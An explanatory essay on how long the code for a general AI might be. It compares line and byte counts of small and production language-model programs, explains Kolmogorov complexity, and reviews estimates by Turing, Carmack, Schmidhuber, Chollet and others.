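# How Long Is the Code of a General AI? Program Length, Data, Compute and the Genome

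## What does it mean to say that a general AI could be a short program?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do. Some researchers and engineers think the core of such a system could be a program of thousands or tens of thousands of lines, which one programmer could read in a few weeks. They usually count only the program that does the learning, not what it learns from. How bold the claim is depends on this choice and on how one measures program length.

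### How a training run works

A learning algorithm is a procedure, written as code, that turns data or experience into a trained system. Today that system is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Most language models use the transformer, a network design published in 2017. A transformer handles text in small units called tokens, and at each token it computes a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens.

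A training run starts with random weights. The code takes a passage from the training data and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It then computes a number called the loss, which is high when the true next tokens got low probabilities. Using the chain rule of calculus, the code works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next passage. Developers call this stage pre-training when the data are a large body of text, and they follow it with post-training on examples, ratings or tasks. The trained model is the network's design and its final weights.

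Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It can grow enormously without making the code longer. The number of layers in the network, the width of each layer and the number of training steps are each set by one number in the code, and raising those numbers adds no lines, at least until the run needs more than one machine.

### Counting one small program

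Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a Python file that trains a very small transformer on a list of names and then generates new ones. Karpathy puts it at 200 lines. It has about 175 without blank lines, and about 155 without blank lines or comments. The count given for the file is about 120 lines in an annotated edition and 240 in Cédric Caruzzo's *attogpt*. These differences may come partly from different versions of the file and partly from different ways of counting.

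Programmers can also reduce the number of lines by making each one longer. Caruzzo rewrote the program in 31 lines of about 100 characters each, which cut the number of lines by 85% but the number of characters by only about two thirds. Bytes are a steadier unit, because a plain character of code takes one byte wherever the programmer breaks the lines. A workable conversion is 50 bytes a line, which is slightly above microgpt's average. At that rate, 10,000 lines of code come to 500,000 bytes, or 4 million bits.

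The number of lines in a program also depends on the programming language. *Porting microgpt to Futhark, Part I* translates the function that computes the network's output into Futhark, a language for parallel computing. The function grew from 33 lines to 51, partly because the Futhark version uses line breaks more liberally. Three smaller functions kept the same number of lines when translated.

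Compression removes much of this slack, because repeated names and habitual phrasing take up little space in a compressed file. In *A GPT Inside a Prime Number*, Henry Zhang (2026) cut the program to 53 lines, compressed it with the standard tool gzip, treated the result as a whole number, and increased that number until it was almost certainly prime. The number has 3,600 digits. Each decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so the whole program, including the training code, fits in about 1,500 bytes.

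These figures don't include the underlying software. Karpathy describes microgpt as free of dependencies, meaning it needs only Python and its standard library. Stan Ulbrych (2026), in *CPython*, counted 2.9 million lines in Python's standard implementation.

| What goes into the count | Lines | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| microgpt as published | 200 | about 10,000 |
| Caruzzo's rewrite | 31 | 3,117 |
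| Zhang's rewrite, compressed | 53 before compression | about 1,500 |
| microgpt and the Python interpreter | 2.9 million | about 145 million |

The last row is a loose upper bound, since microgpt doesn't use most of the interpreter. Still, the size in bytes of the same learning procedure varies by a factor of nearly 100,000, depending on what we leave out. Larger programs raise the same difficulty. The 60 lines in *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) exclude NumPy itself, the numerical library that does the arithmetic. In *can tinygrad win*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2025), asked ChatGPT to estimate the size of the libraries that most AI developers use, and got 3.3 million lines for PyTorch and 400,000 for JAX. These guesses are good to an order of magnitude at best. His own library, tinygrad, is meant to do the same job, including driving the graphics card. In *Five years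 of tinygrad*, geohot (2025) put it at 18,935 lines without tests, though it still relied on Python and on LLVM, an outside compiler toolkit.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity (K) of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and then stops, so it does not depend on anyone's coding style. A string of a million zeros has a very low K, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. Most strings are like the coin flips, because there are too few short programs to print them all. Fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself.

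K still refers to some programming language, and the invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, we take the shortest program for x in the second language and put in front of it an interpreter for that language, written in the first. The result is a program in the first language that prints x. It is longer than the original by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with the languages swapped.

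The constant c hardly matters for a large object. In 2023 Simon Willison noted Karpathy's calculation that Llama 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, is a file of 140 billion bytes. Even if c were as large as the entire Python interpreter, it would be about 0.1% of that. For a 10,000-byte learning program, the same constant would be 14,500 times the size of the program. The theorem also allows a designer to invent a language in which "train a transformer" is a single command, and a good library comes close to being such a language. A claim that a learning program is short is therefore meaningful only if its author has fixed the language and libraries in advance.

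Nobody can calculate K in general, either. Suppose that a program one million bits long could compute it. A short loop around that program could search for the first string with a complexity above two million bits and print it. The loop and the program together would then describe that string in barely more than a million bits, which contradicts its complexity being above two million. People can still establish upper bounds by giving a short description of an object, such as a compressed file together with its decompressor, or a program that generates the object.

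### Code plus data

A training run is itself a program that generates an object, namely the weights. Let W be the final weights, A the code of the learning algorithm, D everything the run learns from, and S the seed, the number that starts the run's random-number generator. Then

K(W) ≤ K(A) + K(D) + K(S) + c.

To see why, write one program that holds the shortest descriptions of A, D and S, unpacks them, runs the code on the data with that seed, and prints the weights. The constant c covers the few instructions that join the parts. (The parts must also mark where they end. With programs that do this for themselves, the inequality holds as written; otherwise it needs a small extra term that grows with the logarithm of the lengths.)

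Microgpt is small enough to compare the size of its trained weights with the size of a Python program that produces them. The file Karpathy released sets the seed to 42 and trains for 1,000 steps, using one name per step. The full list has 32,033 names, according to the printed output in *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, but training uses only 1,000 of them, which take about 7,000 bytes at roughly seven bytes each. The code, those names and the seed together take about 17,000 bytes. The trained network has 4,192 weights, which take about 33,500 bytes at Python's eight bytes each. So although the weights look like noise, the code, names and seed describe them in about half the space.

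For large language models, by contrast, the training text usually takes up far more space than the weights. The weights file is then the shorter description, and K(W) cannot be much larger than that file.

The inequality holds only if D and S include everything that shaped the outcome. That includes human ratings, the tasks and scoring rules of reinforcement-learning environments, and randomness. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) analyzes training that randomly reshuffles the data on every pass, so a longer run uses more random bits. Bits from a physical source can't be compressed and count in full, while bits from a generator with a known seed, as in microgpt, add almost nothing to the sum.

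The inequality does not include compute. Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on a program's running time, so theorists can describe very short universal learners that no computer could run.

### Why a short learner can produce a long model

The inequality gives an upper bound on a trained model's complexity, and the bound rises with the data. How close the model comes to it depends on the learner. A one-line program that copies its input into memory and calls the copy its weights has a trained state exactly as complex as its data. By contrast, a transformer trained with a learning rate of zero ends with the random weights it began with. A billion such weights fill gigabytes, but a few lines of code and a seed can regenerate them, so their complexity is tiny.

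Real models fall somewhere between, and the text they can reproduce sets a lower bound on K(W). If a model reproduces a text T when given a short prompt, then the weights, the code that runs them and the prompt together form a description of T. So K(W) must be at least K(T), minus the length of the running code, the prompt and a constant. If a model can reproduce a million bytes of names, dates and measurements that follow from no rule, its K(W) is about a million bytes or more. A 10,000-byte learning program can't contain that much information, so the information must have come from the data, and no short program can reproduce it without the data.

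The shortest program that does what a trained network does can be far shorter than the file that stores its weights. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), which studies networks that begin to generalise long after memorising their training examples, points out that weights carry random information from initialisation and training, so compressing them directly gives poor estimates of the network's complexity. The paper instead coarsens the weights as far as the loss permits and then compresses the result. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* similarly notes that a randomly initialised network can have highly complex weights but compute a simple function.

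Two further papers measure something closer to a network's information content than its file size. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) considers the set of all weight settings that fit the training examples without error. If random draws land in that set with probability P, the information content is ln(1/P). A solution can be specified by the random seed and the number of draws it took to reach one. If one draw in a million succeeds, writing down that number takes about 20 bits. Recovering the weights this way requires no training data, but the description is longer for data that are harder to fit, because P is smaller. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives, for one class of networks that compute until they halt, a description whose length depends on the magnitude of the weights and not on how many there are. That length is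 roughly N log N bits, up to constant factors, where N is the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to a fixed power. Both results concern upper bounds, and neither gives the true complexity of any large language model.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that AGI could be a short program may mean that the learner is short, that the trained system is short, or that the learner is easy to find. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

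The claim that the learner is short is about A. For an existing system, anyone can check it by measuring the length of the code, given an agreed language and set of libraries. For a system that nobody has built, it is a forecast that AGI will not need a large collection of special-purpose mechanisms, or that any such mechanisms will emerge in training.

A much stronger claim is that the trained system itself is short, so that someone could in principle write it in a few thousand lines, with no training and no data. Today's language models don't support this claim. Nicholas Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* runs GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in about 3,000 bytes of C, but it has to load the weights from separate files. The smallest GPT-2 has some 124 million weights, which take up about 80,000 times as much space as the program even at two bytes each. *GPT in 60 Lines of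 NumPy* also loads weights that OpenAI had already trained. These large files don't refute the claim, because a shorter description might exist. K is uncomputable, so no general method can check whether one does. But the lower bound on length from recitation applies to every model that has absorbed many arbitrary facts. Whether general ability requires so many facts is an open question.

A short learner can still be hard to find. A 10,000-byte program is 80,000 bits, and there are 2^80,000 strings of that length, far too many to try in turn. Finding a good one takes insight or a search that receives useful hints along the way. Even shortening a known method can be slow. Karpathy calls microgpt the product of several earlier projects and "a decade-long obsession", and tinygrad's 18,935 lines took five years, which is about ten lines a day. Something long can also be easy to find. Gradient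 descent routinely finds billions of weights, because each step computes which way to move every one of them. There is no such gradient for the code of a learning algorithm, so someone who changes a line often has to do a training run to discover whether the change helped.

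## Who has estimated the length of a general AI's code, and on what grounds?

Estimates of the length of a general AI's code range from ten lines of pseudocode to the equivalent of about 2.5 million lines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil derived a figure of a million lines from the genome. The estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because some people count only the learner, while others count the whole trained system.

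### Turing's sixty programmers

The oldest of these estimates comes from the mathematician Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The paper introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked how much storage a computer would need to play well. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He leaned toward the lower values and supposed that most of the capacity stored visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if good play took more than 10^9 digits, at least against a blind interrogator. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 digits.

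Turing then estimated the labor needed to write 10^9 binary digits of program. He produced about a thousand digits a day, so he thought about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". That is 3,000 years of one person's work. His arithmetic is right, since 1,000 digits × 60 people × 365 days × 50 years is about 1.1 billion digits. At 50 bytes a line, 10^9 binary digits (125 million bytes) make 2.5 million lines.

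This figure covers the whole adult mind, or as much of it as the game requires, so it estimates the size of the trained system, not of a learner. The arithmetic also rests on a guess, because Turing started from a range spanning five orders of magnitude and reduced it based on his impression of how the brain uses its storage.

Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed programming a child's mind and then teaching it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets," and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. An experimenter would build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the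 process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would help.

Turing gave no length for the child program. He wrote that opinions might vary on how complex it should be. One could make it as simple as possible, or build in a complete system of logical inference, and then definitions and propositions would fill most of the store. He noted that the amount of information a pupil gets from rewards and punishments cannot exceed their number, so the teacher of a simple child machine also needs a language for giving it instructions. He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He had taught one child machine a few things, but said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

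Turing expected machines to play the imitation game well by the end of the century, but by 2000 none had met his standard. His storage estimate of about 10^9 binary digits is harder to judge. The smallest GPT-2 takes up about twice that at two bytes a weight, and it can't keep up a conversation the way a person does. Llama 70B takes up about 10^12 binary digits. But a model's file size is only an upper bound on the length of a program that could do the same thing, so neither file size shows that his figure was too low. Developers have followed the alternative he proposed to programming by hand, which was to build a machine that learns and teach it.

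### Carmack's tens of thousands of lines

John Carmack, who programmed the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, has estimated the code length of something like the child machine. In *John Carmack* (2022), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AGI would probably take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* (2023), he said "a few tens of thousands". He contrasted this with the Chrome browser, at 20 to 30 million lines, and Twitter, at about 20 million by Elon Musk's account. He said one person could write the code for AGI, but could not type that many millions of lines in a lifetime.

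Carmack had in mind an AI that could do any job a person can do through a computer. His estimate covers the learner but not its education. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described the milestone as a system comparable to a toddler with a learning disability, who can still engage with a favorite TV show or video game and learn from it in a recognizably human way. Many engineers and teachers would then work out a curriculum. Unlike ordinary teachers, they could return the system to an earlier state and try a different lesson. The estimate also leaves out the software the learner would run on. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that the language model GPT-3, the image generator Imagen and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold each took thousands of lines of code, on top of a large supporting framework.

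Carmack bases his estimate partly on the genome. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, he said, and the brain's share is about 40 megabytes, "not tightly coded". At 50 bytes a line, 40 megabytes is 800,000 lines. Thirty thousand lines would take only 1.5 megabytes, so his figure follows only if the genome uses about 27 bytes where a programmer would use one. That may be so, but he gave no calculation to support it. The whole genome, at a gigabyte, would be about 20 million lines, roughly the size of the programs he was contrasting with AGI. His genome figures therefore suggest a ceiling of about 800,000 lines, and he needs some other reason to go lower.

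Existing AI code is a better basis for an estimate, since it is already measured in lines. But Carmack didn't regard GPT-3 and similar models as general. They lacked a continuous, lifelong process of learning, and he said they were not close to being "a being". To get from the thousands of lines in existing code to tens of thousands for a general AI, he had to estimate the size of what was missing. He bet that fewer than six key insights remained, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. He was generalizing from the previous decade, in which a handful of fairly simple ideas had produced most of the progress.

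An idea that fits on an envelope can still need a lot of code. If current systems take 5,000 lines, an estimate of 30,000 leaves more than 4,000 lines for each of six new insights. That is ample if the insights are as few and as simple as he expects, but nobody can check that before finding them.

Carmack's view that one person could write the code holds up better. At tinygrad's pace of ten lines a day, 30,000 lines would take about eight years and 20 million lines about 5,500. But most of the difficulty is in finding out what to write. Carmack gave a 60% chance of clear signs of AGI somewhere by 2030 and 95% by 2050, yet he told his investors only that he had a "non-negligible chance" of working out some of the important pieces himself. He said the smart money was still on a team.

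Carmack founded Keen Technologies in 2022 to look for those pieces and raised $20 million. The company later partnered with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as the Canadian research institute Amii announced in *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarizes a talk Carmack gave that year about a robot that plays a real Atari console, using a camera and a robotic joystick. He argued that AI researchers had grown too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, which wait for the program to move, and that robust agents would come only from work on messier physical problems.

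The robot exposes weaknesses in existing learning methods but is not evidence about how long the code for AGI will be. It is also a change of emphasis for Carmack, who said in 2022 that AGI did not need a body and that he would almost write off anyone who made one a cornerstone of their approach. He may still think that and be using the robot only to study learning in real time.

### Ten lines of pseudocode

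Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work with colleagues on recurrent neural networks was used in speech recognition and machine translation, has made the boldest claim. In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said he had believed since the 1970s and 1980s that the essence of intelligence would fit in a short code, "ten lines of pseudocode or something". Those lines would include everything needed to build a system that keeps improving itself.

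Pseudocode is a sketch of a program for human readers. It has no fixed language, so one line can stand for any amount of work, and "ten lines" can't be converted to bytes. For example, a language model's training loop fits easily into ten lines of pseudocode, though microgpt takes about 155 lines of Python.

Schmidhuber gave his reasons, drawn from experience, in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an earlier episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that the problem solvers theorists have proved optimal in the long run take only a few lines, and that the most successful recurrent networks take five lines of pseudocode. Neither example is a general AI that anyone can run, because the provably optimal methods ignore the limits of actual computers and recurrent networks have no such proof behind them. Schmidhuber granted this, saying that a good theory still had to account for limited resources, though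 perhaps only a few small twists were missing.

Fridman told Schmidhuber that his short pseudocode relied on many layers of abstraction. Schmidhuber agreed, and named matrix multiplication, real numbers and calculus among the tools that earlier generations had supplied. "So the final step will be a simple one," he said. Put that way, the claim covers only the last step, written in a language that mathematicians spent centuries building. Any learner has a short program in a rich enough language, which is consistent with the invariance theorem.

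François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras and the ARC benchmark of reasoning puzzles, arrived at a similar figure by different reasoning. According to Summify's *François Chollet* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, he thinks AGI might be a codebase of under 10,000 lines operating on a large knowledge base. The Y Combinator Startup Podcast has a chapter titled "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?"

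Carmack expected to reach AGI with the tools of deep learning, an approach Chollet considers far from optimal. Chollet's lab, Ndea, is trying to replace networks of fitted weights with short symbolic programs, on the principle that the shortest model of some data is the one most likely to generalize. Chollet put the chance of success at 10 to 15%. That principle is a reason to expect short models, but the program that searches for them could still be long. The figure of 10,000 lines seems to rest on an analogy with science, where a few compact principles explain a great deal.

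| Estimate | Length | Bytes, at 50 a line | Not counted | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10^9 binary digits | 125 million | Nothing the game requires | A guess at storage, then a calculation of labor |
| Schmidhuber, 2017 | Ten lines of pseudocode | No fixed size | The mathematics and software underneath | Analogy with known algorithms |
| Carmack, 2022 | Tens of thousands of lines | Roughly 1 to 5 million | Frameworks, data, education | Analogy with AI code, and the genome |
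| Chollet, 2026 | Under 10,000 lines | Under 500,000 | The knowledge base | Analogy with scientific principles |

Nobody in the table calculated the length of a general learner. The genome comes closest to allowing a calculation, because biologists can count its letters. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AGI, reaches the same view from neuroscience, which he also uses to argue for a simple core.

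### The case for complexity

Other researchers have held that intelligence has no short description. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as many small agents, none intelligent on its own. He thought the mind's power came from the diversity of these agents, not from any single principle. On this view, each agent may take only a few lines of code, but the whole program is long because there are many agents and they differ from one another.

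Douglas Lenat tried to build something in that spirit. He began the Cyc project in 1984 on the theory that a machine needs a large stock of common sense before it can learn much, and that people would have to enter it by hand. His staff spent more than a thousand person-years writing millions of facts and rules in a formal language. Turing had estimated that similar work would take 3,000 years, and he wanted to avoid it. Cyc did not become a general intelligence. Language models have since learned a great deal of everyday knowledge by predicting text. Lenat and Chollet may roughly agree on how much an intelligent system has to know, but Chollet leaves the knowledge base out of his 10,000 lines, whereas Lenat considered building it most of the job.

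Yudkowsky (2002), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research organization, made the general argument in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that no simple principle underlies intelligence. He called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He wrote that its subsystems depend on one another as organs do, and that a body without a heart stops working rather than becoming less efficient. He called the hope that one unifying idea would explain the mind, as a few equations explain motion, "physics envy", and blamed it for much of AI's record of failed promises.

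He based part of his case on evolution. An adaptation that needs several genes can't persist unless nearly every member of the species has all of them. If an eye needed five genes and each occurred independently in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Evolution therefore adds one useful change at a time to the genes a species already shares, and the resulting designs don't tend to be elegant. On this account, humans inherit a vast amount of machinery that an amoeba lacks, and AI researchers would have to supply something comparable.

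That is a stronger reason to think the brain's design is complicated than to think every design must be. Yudkowsky accepted that human engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, but he worried that in tidying up the design they would throw away something important. The size of the inherited store is also an empirical question, and Carmack used the genome to argue that it is small.

Yudkowsky also gave a reason why AI's best-known methods are short. He argued that search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms spread because each works alone, without a lot of existing machinery. Lenat's program EURISKO, which could modify its own rules of thumb, got impressive though disputed results, but later researchers hardly reused its ideas. Yudkowsky guessed that this was because its source code was not open and its design was too complex to rebuild in an afternoon. If he was right, Schmidhuber's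 examples are a biased sample, because the best-known algorithms are the ones that are easy to copy. The objection is weaker against Carmack's example of GPT-3, because its developers had the money and the motive to add any component that helped.

Yudkowsky suspected that AI without senses had failed because the senses play a part in thinking, although he conceded that past failure alone was far too general an argument. Language models trained only on text have since learned to translate, write programs and answer questions in many subjects, without anyone writing a separate module for each. Turing came closer on this point, citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

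A trained network may well contain many specialized parts that depend on one another, in which case Yudkowsky could be right about the finished system and Carmack about the program that produces it. Yudkowsky gave no number of lines, so nobody can check him on length. Carmack's and Chollet's estimates are easier to test, since both expect AGI, or clear signs of it, by about 2030, and anyone with access to its code could then count the lines.

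## How short is the code that trains a language model, and how long is it in production?

Carmack based his estimate partly on the length of existing AI code, much of which is public. A complete program that trains a very small language model takes about 200 lines. Training a model that can hold a simple conversation takes about 8,000 lines. The programs that companies use to run language models for many users at once have 100,000 lines or more. Most of these programs also rely on libraries with millions of lines.

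### Microgpt, part by part

When Karpathy announced microgpt on 11 February 2026, he said it was 243 lines long (the announcement appears in gu-log's *Karpathy's Ultimate Reduction*, 2026). In a guide posted on his blog the next day, he gave the length as 200 lines, so Caruzzo's count of 240 probably refers to the first version.

The program has about 155 lines without blank lines and comments, and eleven of them handle the data. It downloads a file of 32,033 first names, shuffles them and treats each name as a document, where a large training run would use a web page. It then numbers the 26 letters and adds a 27th token that marks where a name begins and ends. The name "emma" becomes six tokens: the marker, four letters and the marker again. The model predicts the next token at each position except the last, so it makes five predictions for this name.

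Another 38 lines carry out automatic differentiation, the part of training that applies the chain rule. Every number in the calculation is an object that stores its value, the numbers it came from, and its rate of change with respect to each of them. For example, if c = a × b, the rate of change of c with respect to a is b. Microgpt has such rules for six operations (addition, multiplication, powers, logarithms, exponentials, and replacing negative numbers with zero) and builds subtraction and division from them.

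After computing the loss, the program works backward through the calculation. It multiplies the rates of change along each path from the loss to a weight, and adds the results when several paths lead to the same weight. In Karpathy's example, L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. L changes with a at a rate of 3 through the product and 1 through the added a. The total rate is 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004. The PyTorch library gives the same answer.

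Sixty lines define the network. The first 16 set its size and fill it with random weights. It has one layer, represents each token as 16 numbers, and processes at most 16 tokens at a time, which is enough because the longest name has 15 letters. Of the 4,192 weights, 432 represent the tokens (27 × 16) and 256 represent the positions (16 × 16). Attention uses 1,024, a step called the multilayer perceptron uses 2,048, and the last 432 turn the result into a score for each possible next token.

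The other 44 lines do the network's calculation. The network looks up 16 numbers for the current token and 16 for its position and adds the two lists together. Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens. The network uses the current token's numbers to compute three new lists, called the query, the key and the value, and splits each among four "heads" that work separately on four numbers apiece. A head compares the current query with the key of every token so far by multiplying them number by number, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of 4. It converts these scores into shares that add up to 1, then averages the tokens' values, weighted by those shares. In Karpathy's example, the query at the second "m" in "emma" might come to favor recent vowels, which would give the "e" a large share.

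The multilayer perceptron works on each token separately. It expands the 16 numbers to 64, replaces any negative numbers with zero and reduces the list back to 16. The network then computes 27 scores and turns them into probabilities for the next token.

Eleven lines implement Adam, the optimizer, which decides how far to move each weight. For every weight p, Adam keeps a running average m of its recent gradients (the rates that automatic differentiation found) and a running average v of their squares. After correcting both for having started at zero, it applies

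p ← p − η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because of the division by √v, a weight whose gradients are always small still moves at a useful speed. Microgpt lowers η steadily toward zero over the run.

The training loop takes 16 lines and runs these parts for 1,000 steps, using one name per step. The loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct next token. It starts at about 3.3, or −ln(1/27), which is the loss from guessing evenly among 27 tokens. By the end it is around 2.37, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 9%, up from just under 4%. The run takes about a minute on Karpathy's MacBook.

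The last 14 lines generate new names. The program feeds in the marker, draws a letter at random according to the network's probabilities, feeds that letter back in, and repeats this until it draws the marker again. Karpathy's samples include "karia" and "vialan", along with real names such as "anna".

### From microgpt to a chatbot

Karpathy had written longer programs of this kind before microgpt. One was nanoGPT, which Willison (2023) put at about 600 lines of Python. *nanoGPT*, a reader's notes on the code, gives about 300 lines for the model and 300 for the training loop. The program can reproduce the smallest GPT-2 in about four days on eight NVIDIA A100 chips. Unlike microgpt, it relies on PyTorch for automatic differentiation, and the 600 lines don't include PyTorch, which is far longer.

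Karpathy then wrote a version without PyTorch. His *llm.c* is in C and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its chips, and needs neither the 245 megabytes of PyTorch nor the 107 megabytes of Python. Willison (2024) reported in May 2024 that it was 4,000 lines long. A simpler version that runs on an ordinary processor has about 1,000 lines. Karpathy wrote that the main version was about 7% faster than PyTorch at the time. He also wrote that he might reject a change that made it 2% faster but added 500 lines of complex code, so its length depends on his taste as well as the size of the task. The 4,000 lines don't include the compiler, NVIDIA's drivers and libraries, or the Python scripts that prepare the data.

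The first of these programs to produce a chatbot was nanochat, which Willison (2025) described at its launch in October 2025 as about 8,000 lines, mostly Python on PyTorch. An early edition of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) lists 8,304 lines in 44 files, or about 334,000 characters. The code covers every stage from the tokenizer to a web page for chatting with the model. The cheapest run took about four hours on eight of NVIDIA's newer H100 chips and cost about $100. A run of about 33 hours, costing about $800, used the same code to train a model with 1.9 billion weights on 38 billion tokens. Karpathy wrote that this model beat GPT-2 but fell far short of GPT-5 and made a lot of mistakes, "a bit like children".

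The spring 2026 version of *nanochat* has 8,304 lines, already close to Chollet's limit of 10,000, but most of them are not part of a learning algorithm. One file defines the network, one defines the optimizer, and five evaluate the results. Others download data, save the model, run it and display the chat page. The count leaves out PyTorch and the other outside packages, and just listing the exact versions of those packages takes 2,004 lines.

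### Production software

Companies that offer a model to the public need serving software, which runs the trained model for many users at once. One widely used program, vLLM, has more than 100,000 lines of C++, CUDA and Python according to Morph's *nano-vLLM* (2026), though this is a vendor's round number. SGLang, a competing program, had nearly 300,000 lines of Python in December 2025, according to LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025), which was written by SGLang's developers.

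vLLM and SGLang both have small rewrites. Nano-vLLM does the core of vLLM's job in 1,200 lines, and *Mini-SGLang* has about 5,000, according to its documentation. LMSYS says Mini-SGLang keeps the features responsible for SGLang's speed. If so, most of the 300,000 lines aren't needed for the basic method or its speed. They presumably support more models, hardware and options. Mini-SGLang runs only on Linux and relies on outside libraries for its heaviest calculations.

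| Program | Date of count | Lines | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | February 2026 | 200 | Python |
| nanoGPT | January 2023 | about 600 | Python, PyTorch, data preparation |
| llm.c, ordinary processor | June 2024 | about 1,000 | Compiler, data preparation |
| llm.c, NVIDIA chips | May 2024 | about 4,000 | Compiler, drivers, NVIDIA's libraries, data preparation |
| nanochat | October 2025 | 8,304 | Python, PyTorch, other packages |
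| nano-vLLM | April 2026 | 1,200 | Training, Python, PyTorch |
| Mini-SGLang | December 2025 | about 5,000 | Training, Python, PyTorch, outside code for the chips |
| vLLM | April 2026 | over 100,000 | Training, PyTorch, drivers |
| SGLang | December 2025 | nearly 300,000 | Training, PyTorch, any code not in Python |
| PyTorch | 2025 | 3.3 million, by ChatGPT's estimate | Python, drivers |

NVIDIA publishes *Megatron LM*, a set of programs built on PyTorch for training very large models. NVIDIA calls it lightweight, but the code that spreads the work over many chips is in a separate library, Megatron Core. The companies with the strongest models do not publish their training code, so outsiders can't count its lines. Carmack's remark that GPT-3 took thousands of lines on top of a large framework is plausible, given the length of nanoGPT and nanochat, but it describes a model from 2020.

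### What the extra lines do

Many of the extra lines spread the work over several chips. The simplest method gives each chip a copy of the model and a different piece of the text, then averages the gradients after every step. Nanochat does this with eight chips. Karpathy writes that nanochat gives nearly identical results on one chip but takes eight times as long.

A larger model doesn't fit on one chip. NVIDIA reports using Megatron Core to train models of up to 462 billion weights on as many as 6,144 H100s. At two bytes each, that many weights take up 924 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone would fill twelve chips, and training also has to store the gradients and Adam's running averages. Megatron Core therefore also splits each layer's calculations among several chips and places different layers on different chips. This requires code that sends every intermediate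 result to the right chip at the right time and keeps the chips from waiting for each other.

Number formats also add code. Microgpt uses Python's ordinary numbers, which take eight bytes each. Nanochat does most of its arithmetic in a two-byte format, which is much faster on recent chips and uses less memory. But training changes weights by small amounts, and the two-byte format keeps only two or three significant digits, so adding 0.1% to a weight would leave it unchanged. Nanochat therefore stores the weights of its attention and perceptron steps in four bytes each and converts them to two for each pass through the network. To save memory, it always keeps the tables of numbers that represent tokens in the two-byte format. With another two-byte format, small gradients can round down to zero, so the code has to scale them up first and back down afterward.

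Wang (2026) points out that Karpathy's nanochat supports training in a one-byte format with about 150 lines of code, compared with about 2,000 in torchao, PyTorch's library for such formats. A library has to work with models its developers have never seen, while nanochat's code only has to work with one.

A long run also has to keep going when hardware fails. If each chip failed once in five years, a run on 6,144 chips would lose one about every seven hours. Large training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to continue, so that a failure loses only the work done since the last copy. Nanochat has one file for saving and loading checkpoints. Megatron Core does more, and the release notes in NVIDIA's *Megatron LM* list improvements to "training resiliency" in 2024 and support for training across several data centers in 2025. Microgpt saves no checkpoints, since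 a crash would lose at most a minute of work.

Production models need code to prepare their training data. Karpathy writes that they train on trillions of tokens, which developers have to filter for quality, deduplicate and mix in chosen proportions. The tokenizer is also more complicated than microgpt's. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pairs until it has about 100,000 tokens. A common word then counts as one token, so the model sees more text for the same amount of calculation. Nanochat originally did this merging in Rust, a faster language than Python.

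Post-training turns a model that continues documents into one that answers questions. The first stage trains the model as before, but on example conversations instead of documents. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Nanochat includes code for both stages. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, an early nanochat model got 2.5% right after an intermediate stage of training, 4.6% after the example conversations and 7.6% after reinforcement learning.

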